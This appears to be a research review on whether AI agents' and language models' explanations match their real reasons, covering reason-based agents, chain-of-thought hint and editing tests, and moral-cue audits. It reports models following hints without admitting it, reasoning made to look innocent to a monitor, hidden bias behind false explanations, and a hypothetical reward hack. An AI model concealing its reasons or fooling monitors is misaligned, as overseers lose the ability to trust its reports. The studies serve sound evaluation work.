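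In their example, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would send it towards a different person. Under a "do no harm" principle, an action is permissible if it causes no bad consequence, and it causes a consequence if that consequence would not have happened without it. HERA therefore forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining. It can give two kinds of reason:

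- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the judgement. For example, refraining causes neither the first person's death nor the second person's survival.
- A necessary reason is a condition without which the judgement would be reversed. Here, it was necessary that refraining did not cause the first person's death.

A necessary reason in this sense is an operative reason for the judgement, and the program computes it without guesswork. But people supplied the principle and the description of the case. Lindner and Möllney point out that under a different principle, which depends only on the action itself, pulling the lever is permitted if the modeller has marked it as neutral and forbidden if the modeller has marked it as bad. The explanation correctly describes how the program reached its judgement, but the modeller may have taken the most contentious step.

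### Learning reasons from a moral judge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, combine explicit reasons with a learning agent. The agent must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent may also knock people in if it walks into them on the bridge.

The agent reasons with default rules, which link a fact to a duty but can give way to other rules. The framework comes from the philosopher John Horty. Two rules matter here:

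- Bridge rule: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- Rescue rule: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

The agent also has an order of priority among its rules. A rule is binding if its fact holds, no rule the agent has accepted contradicts it, and no higher-ranked rule whose fact holds overrides it. If the rescue rule ranks higher, the possible cases are:

| Facts | Can the agent satisfy both rules? | Binding | What the agent does |
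|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the bridge | Only the bridge rule applies | Bridge rule | Continues the delivery without pushing anyone |
| Someone in the water | Only the rescue rule applies | Rescue rule | Leaves the delivery and goes to the rescue |
| Both, with a clear route | Yes | Both | Goes to the rescue without pushing anyone |
| Both, with the route blocked | No | Rescue rule | Goes to the rescue, even if it pushes someone off |

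Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested a version of this agent. It turns duties into movements in two ways. A duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, hands control to a network trained for that task. A duty to avoid something leaves the delivery network in control but adds a shield, a filter that blocks certain actions:

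Shield(*s*) = the actions in state *s* that are safe under every binding duty

The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge. The judge could be a person or a group of people, though in the experiments it was another program. When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the duty the agent should have followed and the fact that supports that duty. The agent adds the rule if it doesn't have it, and ranks it above the rules it just acted on.

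Suppose the agent has learned both rules but no order between them. It is standing just above a person on the bridge, and someone else is drowning on the far side. The rescue network selects moving down, but the shield for the bridge rule forbids it. No action satisfies both rules, so the agent detects a conflict and chooses at random which rule to follow. Suppose it chooses the bridge rule. It then moves left, because the delivery network rates that highest among the permitted actions. The judge replies that someone is in the water, so the agent should have gone to the rescue. From then on the rescue rule has priority, and in the same position the agent moves down.

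Many people would disagree with this order. Some philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which would favour the person on the bridge. Dargasz defends the order only on the assumption that the judge doesn't know how long the swimmer can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in. An advantage of the design is that critics can find the priority written down and ask the judge to change it.

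### What the agent did

Dargasz compared the agent with one that learned from a single combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing anyone. Each played 1,000 episodes of the bridge game:

| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

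The reason-based agent pushed someone only in the 44 episodes where it detected a conflict, as expected from its rules, so its stated reasons were a very good guide to when it would push. The reward-trained agent did better by waiting for the bridge to clear, because this version of the game always left enough time to wait. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait for them.

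Dargasz argues that the reward-trained agent had learned quirks of one small simulation that would fail elsewhere. This is fair, but the reason-based agent has the opposite fault of ignoring the odds of success, which might seem reckless in a human rescuer. Dargasz started it repeatedly in the blocked-bridge dilemma, where a collision pushed the person into the water half the time. When a swimmer had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed 456 people in. When the chance rose to 30 per cent, it made only 413 rescues and still pushed in 450. Its explanation would have been the same in both cases, and faithful, because the odds of success played no part in its choice.

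### Where the reasons stop

The bridge rule explains why the agent didn't move down, but not why it moved left instead of staying where it was. The delivery network made that choice. A shield can rule out actions, but an opaque network still selects from those that remain.

A binding rescue rule determines the agent's task, but it specifies only "rescue", and the network learned from rewards how to do that. In one experiment, Dargasz trained the agent in a world where people always fell in at the same spot on the shore, then moved the spot to a bridge. Someone ended up in the water in 396 of the 1,000 test episodes, but the agent made only 99 rescues because it kept heading for the old spot. The rescue network had probably memorised the route, and a newly trained one solved the problem. The agent would have explained each trip to the old spot by saying that someone was in the water and it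 had a duty to rescue them. That was why it abandoned the delivery, but it doesn't explain why the agent went to the wrong place.

The judge's interpretation of a duty can also differ from what the network learned to do. The judge took the bridge rule to mean that the agent should stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. The network was penalized only for actual pushes, so it learned to walk onto the bridge and stop just short of the person. Dargasz gives a more disturbing hypothetical case, in which the designers reward the rescue network for each person it pulls out. The network might then have learned to push people in so that it could rescue them, even if the written rules were faultless.

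Dargasz identifies a further problem in a proposed extension that would make the agent less rigid by letting it treat a rescue as good enough if the expected success is above some threshold. In the blocked-bridge case, waiting one step might then satisfy the rescue rule. The agent would detect no conflict, wait, and report that it was acting on both duties. An onlooker who saw it standing still while someone drowned might not accept that it was carrying out a rescue. A slightly higher threshold would have sent it straight across the bridge, so the threshold would be an operative reason that the explanation omits.

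Dargasz proposes to state the threshold in a separate rule, which would give not pushing priority if waiting leaves a good enough chance of rescue. The number would then appear in the explanation, where the judge could challenge it. But the shield needs a threshold too. In the existing agent, the shield blocks an action if a network estimates the risk of pushing someone at more than 0.8. This worked when every collision pushed the person in. If the designers retrained the network in a world where only half of collisions did so, an accurate estimate would be about 0.5. The shield would then let the agent walk into people, although the wording of the bridge rule would not change.

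### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for accepting such difficulties. She argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, not opaque models with a second model to explain them. A separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, people could use it instead. Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, a simple model often performs about as well as a complex one.

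Vijayaraghavan and Badea also make Rudin's point that if nobody can read a model, its owner can get away with bad decisions about individuals as long as the model performs well enough on average. The uninsured man with chest pain cannot show that the triage agent wronged him if all he can see is the hospital's overall results.

The argument is convincing for a triage agent that receives a few dozen fields. It is harder to apply to agents that receive images, because something must first turn the pixels into concepts. Delfosse and colleagues mostly avoided this step by reading the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. They also hid 5 per cent of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels, and performance fell noticeably only in *Kangaroo*. But the agents in that test chose their actions with networks, so the test does not show how much such errors would affect trees.

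An opaque extractor can also hide the reason, as the label on a reward component can. For example, a network that turns a patient's scans and forms into a severity score might learn to give insured patients higher scores. A readable tree that uses the score would then show a medical reason for a decision that depends on insurance. The reason-based agent has a similar weakness, because its simulation reports whether anyone is on the bridge or in the water, whereas a robot would have to work that out from its cameras.

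Some designs let information bypass the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier agent with an optional channel that carries unnamed information directly to the part that chooses actions. They left the channel out of SCoBots because a list of concepts is not a full explanation if the agent can also use information that isn't on the list.

Size can also make a tree unreadable. Delfosse and colleagues cite a proof that networks of a common type are equivalent to decision trees, so a policy is not readable just because it is a tree. A full tree with 20 levels of tests has over a million endpoints. A person could follow the 20 tests behind one decision, but could not read the whole tree to check that it never does anything terrible. Good concepts help to keep trees small. For example, checking whether two objects are within a certain distance of each other takes one test if the tree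 is given the distance, but many tests to approximate if it is given only their positions.

Making the agents readable reduced their performance in these games, but only a little. Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as deep agents on all nine games and slightly better on five, including *Boxing*. However, the *Boxing* agent scored 97.1 with all its concepts and only 69.0 after pruning, which removed the objects' previous positions, among other things. The deep agent scored 90.3. In six games, tree agents also got worse when the researchers removed the relations between objects, while agents that chose actions with a network could mostly infer these relations themselves. A readable agent therefore depends heavily on its designers' choice of concepts. The designers of SCoBots included no concept for a maze, which an agent would need in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

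### How much readability is enough?

Because full readability is expensive, Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose a minimum for each kind of agent that makes moral decisions. They arrange interpretability in levels, roughly by how hard each is to build. An unexplained black box is at the bottom, followed by a black box with post-hoc explanations. Next comes algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the agent learns and what limits its behaviour. The highest level is decomposability, which in this setting means an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision. Their main recommendations are:

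| Kind of agent | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box for a narrow, well-defined task | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups of people |
| Agent with a single purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour, as logical rules or limits on probabilities |
| General-purpose agent | The same guarantees, plus step-by-step explanations for particular tasks |
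| Many agents acting together | Guarantees for each agent that combine into guarantees for the group |
| Agent that serves several kinds of people | Explanations suited to each, for instance technical ones for developers and plain text for users |

Vijayaraghavan and Badea's general principle is that agents with more power to affect the world need to be more interpretable. They also advise against agents that learn their morality entirely from data, and recommend keeping moral objectives separate from performance objectives. The delivery agent fits that advice well, since it learns its duties from a judge and its route from rewards. Vijayaraghavan and Badea present their guidance as provisional and based on limited evidence.

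Grading the requirement by risk is sensible, since a film recommender does not need a readable policy. But the levels measure how difficult an explanation is to provide, which is a poor indicator of whether it is true. The minimum for a black box is especially weak. The hospital's false claim about severity would meet it, because the claim is consistent across every group in the records. A better minimum would also require tests by intervention.

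## When a language model explains itself, does it state its reasons?

A language model can explain its own decisions. Suppose the hospital replaces its triage agent with a language model that reads each patient's notes. A nurse can ask why one patient should go ahead of another, and the model will reply with a fluent paragraph. Developers train language models to write coherent and helpful text, but an explanation can be both without matching how the model made its choice. People may still be inclined to treat it as a first-hand account, because the same network made the choice and wrote the explanation.

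### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. It therefore matters whether an explanation comes before or after the answer.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and it can help produce that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model works out that the third side is 13 and writes this down. It can then use the written "13" when it adds the three sides to get 30. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. It may still be accurate, but only if the model can recover how it reached the answer.

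Developers have trained many recent language models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought in a separate section before the visible reply. The chain need not contain the real reason for the answer, because the network may have computed the answer before the chain begins. Some models also solve more problems when they write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. This suggests that a chain may help partly by giving the network more steps of computation, regardless of what the words mean.

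### Planting a hint

The most common test of a self-explanation is an intervention. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced its choice. The experimenter then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues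 found the same fault in reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought treated the answer as depending on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a weak predictor of its rate.

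DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgement. The rate also depended on how he counted. His second method searched the chain for telltale words, then sent any chain without them to a panel of three language models. These are the acknowledgement rates from both methods, in per cent:

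| Hint in favour of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert professor believes it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from an answer key accessed without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Nearly every chain of thought that followed the professor's hint mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of these mentions as acknowledgements. A model can mention the professor's view, then give its own argument and present the professor's answer as if it had reached it independently. A reader would know about the hint but not that it determined the answer.

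People who see only a model's final reply learn less than those who also see its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the visible reply separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent of cases, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the reply in 0.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies.

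These figures are rough because the search counted words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. The prompt also told models to select one answer, so some replies may have been too short to give any reason. The gap is still a practical problem because many users never see the reasoning.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added hints to medical questions given to commercial models from three companies. The models followed wrong hints 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases where it was wrong, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

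A high rate of acknowledgement doesn't show that a model's explanations are faithful, because a model could achieve it by citing every hint it is given. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) included cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the hint. In one set, the hint was the user's own opinion, stated before the user asked for a verdict on a personal dispute. When the researchers asked two Qwen models why they had given their verdicts, the models almost never cited the user's opinion. The researchers then showed the same conversations to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it why the Qwen models had answered as they did. It cited the user's opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference, so it would have scored perfectly on a test limited to cases where the hint changed the answer.

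### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Other tests change the chain of thought itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the altered text. They found that the chain's influence varied widely between tasks.

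Models can also correct mistakes in their written reasoning without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the third side of a triangle as 16, but then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. Nothing in the text explains the change from 16 to 13, so the model must have done some of the computation outside the text.

Editing tests share two weaknesses with interventions on other agents. Deleting a step the model used may not change the answer if the network can reach it another way. An edited chain may also be text the model would never have written, so the model's response may reflect the oddness of the text.

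Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave hints to three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the chains that omitted the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. Many chains therefore influenced the answer even though they omitted the hint.

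They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the chain. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the chain the model writes without the hint and *c*ₕ the chain it writes with it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added and the old chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the old chain is replaced with the one the hint produced, but the hint itself is left out. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 at first, 0.30 with the hint and the old chain, and 0.40 with the new chain and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.30. With hints from a professor, the small models showed a clear indirect effect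 on every task, even when the chain did not mention the professor.

This is good evidence that the chains affected the decisions, but a chain can affect a decision without revealing the reason for it. If an administrator's note tells the triage model to favour insured patients, the model might write a chain that dwells on an insured patient's fever and passes over another patient's chest pain. That chain might well produce the decision, but a nurse who read it would not learn about the note.

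*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the model's reasoning instead of the question. One inserted fragment is an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because he is human and the model hates humans. As the title indicates, such fragments affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this influence.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

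Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a chain unfaithful just because it omits a hint, since a short text has to leave out most of what a network does. If the hint is omitted only for brevity, they argue, it should turn up in further attempts. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance came close to 0.9 for one small model with 16 attempts, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden tags or when black squares marked the suggested answer.

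The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because a user normally sees one attempt rather than 16. If each attempt had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. The program that checked chains for mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. The researchers repeated their editing tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

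Many of these chains can fairly be called incomplete, and no explanation can include everything. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can leave out most of the computation, provided it includes the factors that mattered. But the experimenters chose cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the hint was surely one of those factors.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests become less useful as models stop following hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore ask, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this test counterfactual simulation. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question.

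Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading commercial models of late 2025. Their 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for driverless cars. They paired real records that differed in at most two features, rather than inventing altered questions, and used a separate procedure for the dilemmas. Five language models each predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, once without its explanation of its first answer and once with it.

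If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation produced 30 per cent of the possible improvement. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

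All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11 to 37 per cent. Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations as highly misleading if they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Between 5 and 15 per cent were. Here are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
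| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Some errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers partly at random can't be fully predictable. For Qwen 3 32B, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 77.8 per cent. The actual gain was 35.6 per cent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

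GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. In the dilemma, four men would die if a car continued straight ahead and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved into the men. The stated principle does not mention gender, so anyone relying on it would have expected the model to continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, and the explanations gave no sign that gender could matter. The models answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

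The dilemmas had the lowest average gain of any dataset, at 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. The explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions about the dilemmas worse. In the other datasets, misleading explanations were mostly associated with ordinary features. In the income questions, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not.

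Part of the average gain came from correcting a common error. Without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that a change in the question would change the answer. One predictor made this error in 35.4 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2 per cent when it had the explanation. The two strongest predictors made it less often and had less room to improve. Their accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their gain was also smaller as a share of the possible improvement, at about 24 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent when Qwen 3 32B was the predictor.

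*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gave a similar task to both people and language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

### Does the model know more than an outsider?

An explanation could help with prediction just because it is sensible. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations helped prediction more, by between 1.7 percentage points of NSG (Gemma 3) and 4.3 (GPT-5). The advantage remained even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

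A model's own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over outsiders'. The GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9 per cent, and outsiders' explanations gave 31.7 per cent. Across the five families, outsiders' explanations provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain that the models' own did. The outsiders had no access to the other model's reasoning and could only suggest why someone might give that answer. A well-informed guess could therefore supply most of the gain, much as outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's work guessed the reasons that participants gave for their own choices.

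The remaining advantage need not come from introspection. A model that weighs cholesterol heavily when it diagnoses heart disease may also tend to write about cholesterol when it justifies a diagnosis, without using any record of how it reached that diagnosis. An outsider with different tendencies would write about something else.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that allows for such habits. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One version of each model learned from experiments on itself, and another learned from experiments on the other model. A model with private information about itself should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider trained on the same evidence, but in both cases the outsider did just as well. The researchers note that another team did find an advantage for self-prediction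 with the same two models, in a narrower test using hints, and say they are unsure why the results differ. It is still an open question whether language models have any special access to their own reasons.

### Prediction and cause

An explanation can help someone predict a decision without identifying its cause. Suppose the triage model ranks patients by insurance, but its explanation is that severe patients go first, and this fits every patient in the hospital's records. The predictors see a severe, insured patient go first and must work out what will happen to a mild, uninsured one. The two records differ in only two features, so they could be paired in a test like that of Mayne and colleagues. The false explanation leads to the right prediction every time. If it raised accuracy from 0.70 to 1, its NSG would be a perfect 1.

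Drawing altered questions from real records avoids patients whose details make no medical sense. But it also preserves the accidental patterns in those records, so the test may never include a patient who would show that the explanation is false. Patterns in real datasets are rarely as regular as those in the hospital's records, but closely related features can cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

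Finding a cause takes experiments that separate the possible explanations. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that runs such experiments on odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers produced by a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the inputs "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names were a reason for the mistake. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. An investigation costs one or two dollars. The researchers regard these explanations as claims about the model's behaviour, not about what happens inside the network, and they expect many to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

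A language model can also explain a decision by showing what change to the input would reverse it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text, then to make the smallest edit that would reverse their classification. They fed the edited text back to see whether it worked. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Telling the models to identify the key evidence first made their explanations more plausible, in that the edits more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but less faithful, in that the edits reversed the classification less often.

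A successful edit doesn't show everything the original classification depended on. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" throughout a film review would reverse most models' classifications, including that of a model also influenced by the director's name.

### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a decision unless someone has verified it. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7 per cent relied on it as an account of what a model was doing. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 (40 per cent) did so. If a paper diagnoses a model's errors by reading its reasoning, the diagnosis is unreliable if that reasoning did not produce the errors.

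They expect the mismatch to persist because a network can recall a fact, recognise a pattern and carry out a calculation in parallel, while a chain of thought presents one line of steps. Training can make the mismatch worse. When developers reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent to a monitor, it can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehave.

There are good replies to the criticism that chains of thought are unfaithful. A task may be too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps, in which case at least some of those steps must contribute to the answer. A monitor can also catch a bad plan if the model writes down any part of it, so a chain can be useful without being complete. And people often misreport their own reasons, so it seems unfair to demand perfect faithfulness from a model. Barez and colleagues respond to this last point that people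 in important roles are checked against documents and other evidence, whereas readers often accept a chain of thought without any checks. They add that researchers can examine a network's internal states in ways that would be wrong or impossible with a person.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Mayne and colleagues warn that their positive results are averages, which may not be enough where a single failure would be dangerous, and the models they tested had no obvious incentive to hide anything. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give an untested chain. The evidence supports using one as a source of hypotheses. In Young's study, hints went unacknowledged in about 30 per cent of cases,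 so the absence of a factor from a chain is weak evidence that the factor played no part.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests can establish whether a model's explanation states its reasons. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its output. It may also answer from general knowledge after the experimenter has deleted the relevant words. Testing can still be useful, but these problems are reasons to repeat each test many times and to include harmless edits for comparison, as a drug trial includes a placebo.

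They suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate instead of reports of how the model decided. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. This works when the doctor can check the argument independently. If the triage model writes that a patient's test results rule out a heart attack, the doctor can look at the results. But she can't tell from the argument whether the model would have written the same thing if the patient had insurance.

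## Do stated moral reasons match what moves moral choices?

No test result can settle whether one patient deserves the last hospital bed more than another, and well-informed people may disagree. A model can therefore give an explanation of a moral choice that is convincing and that nobody can show to be wrong.

Training adds to the problem because developers often train language models to give answers that human raters approve of. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training rewards appeals to human rights, universal principles and the prevention of harm. A model can learn to write such appeals whether or not they affect its choices. People also find models' moral justifications persuasive. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people perceived them as comparable to, or better than, those of professional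 ethicists.

The reasons a model states may also depend on when it gives them. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 600 trolley problems, in which saving some people means sacrificing others. Chains of thought tended to appeal to duties, while explanations written after the answer appealed more to good consequences. Reasoning first can change how a model decides, so both kinds of explanation could be accurate. But someone who read only the chains of thought would get a different impression of how the model makes moral choices than someone who read only the later explanations.

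It is also hard to design a good experiment without agreed answers. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, strongly worded messages led the models to correct 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8 per cent of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure equally in either direction. But without any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's answers to the two-option moral questions only 50.3 per cent of the time. If the benchmark's answers are unrelated to the models' own judgements, the labels "right" and "wrong" are arbitrary, and the two rates would be about equal anyway.

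### Pushing in both directions

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, avoid the need for a right answer. They ask a model to choose between two options, then repeat the question with a short cue favouring one option, and again with a matching cue favouring the other. They used three sets of questions:

- **Moral triage:** The model chooses which of two groups to save from death. Each group has one to ten people, and the groups differ in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality.
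- **BBQ:** The model answers a question that the text leaves open, such as whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The researchers removed the option to answer "unknown".
- **DailyDilemmas:** The model resolves an everyday conflict, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. Here the cue favours a value, such as courage, instead of a group.

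There were seven kinds of cue, including the user's own preference, a survey result and three worked examples. The models came from five families (DeepSeek, Grok, GPT-5.2, Llama and Qwen), and the researchers tested them with and without reasoning. If *f*₀(A) is how often a model chooses option A without a cue, and *f*ₐ(A) is how often it does so when the cue favours A, then

effect = *f*ₐ(A) − *f*₀(A)

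A negative effect means that the cue backfired, making the model less likely to choose the option it favoured.

On average, a cue shifted the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points on moral triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the questions without a cue changed the rates by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. In an extreme case, the rate at which DeepSeek chose one group went from 47 per cent to 2 or 95 per cent, depending on which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would supposedly favour.

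These experiments are good evidence that the cues were among the actual reasons for the models' decisions, because the choice the models faced stayed the same while the cue changed. The content of the cue usually mattered too. When the researchers substituted an irrelevant sentence about the same group, such as one about its taste for jazz, the effects were less than half as large for most models. But even nonsense sometimes had an effect. Adding a false sum to the prompt, which no sensible moral justification would mention, reduced GPT-5.2's preference for saving poor people over rich people by about 11 points.

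A model that seems impartial can also respond unevenly to cues. In about 40 per cent of the triage and BBQ cases where a model showed no clear preference without a cue, the effects of the two cues differed significantly. For example, without a cue, Grok chose to save men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male made no difference, but telling it that it was female led it to save the women 99 per cent of the time.

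Backfires made up 17.7 per cent of the statistically significant effects on triage, 10.5 per cent on BBQ and 0.2 per cent on DailyDilemmas. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was the most prone to them. In a small pilot, it had to decide which patients to treat first after a disaster. One group had come by private ambulance from a residential community, and the other had walked from a bus terminal.

| Cue | How often GPT-5.2 put the bus-terminal patients first |
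|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| The chief of emergency medicine prefers the private-ambulance patients | 88% |
| The chief of emergency medicine prefers the bus-terminal patients | 81% |

Both cues helped the bus-terminal patients, so an investigator who tried only the last cue would wrongly conclude that the model obeys the chief. Flipping the cue revealed this pattern but not the reason for it.

### Naming the cue but denying its effect

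Blandfort and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their decision and whether it had affected their choice. Another language model classified the replies. These are the results for conditions in which the cue had a significant effect:

| Model and questions | Effect of the cue | Trials | Named the cue and admitted an effect | Named the cue and denied an effect |
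|---|---|---|---|---|
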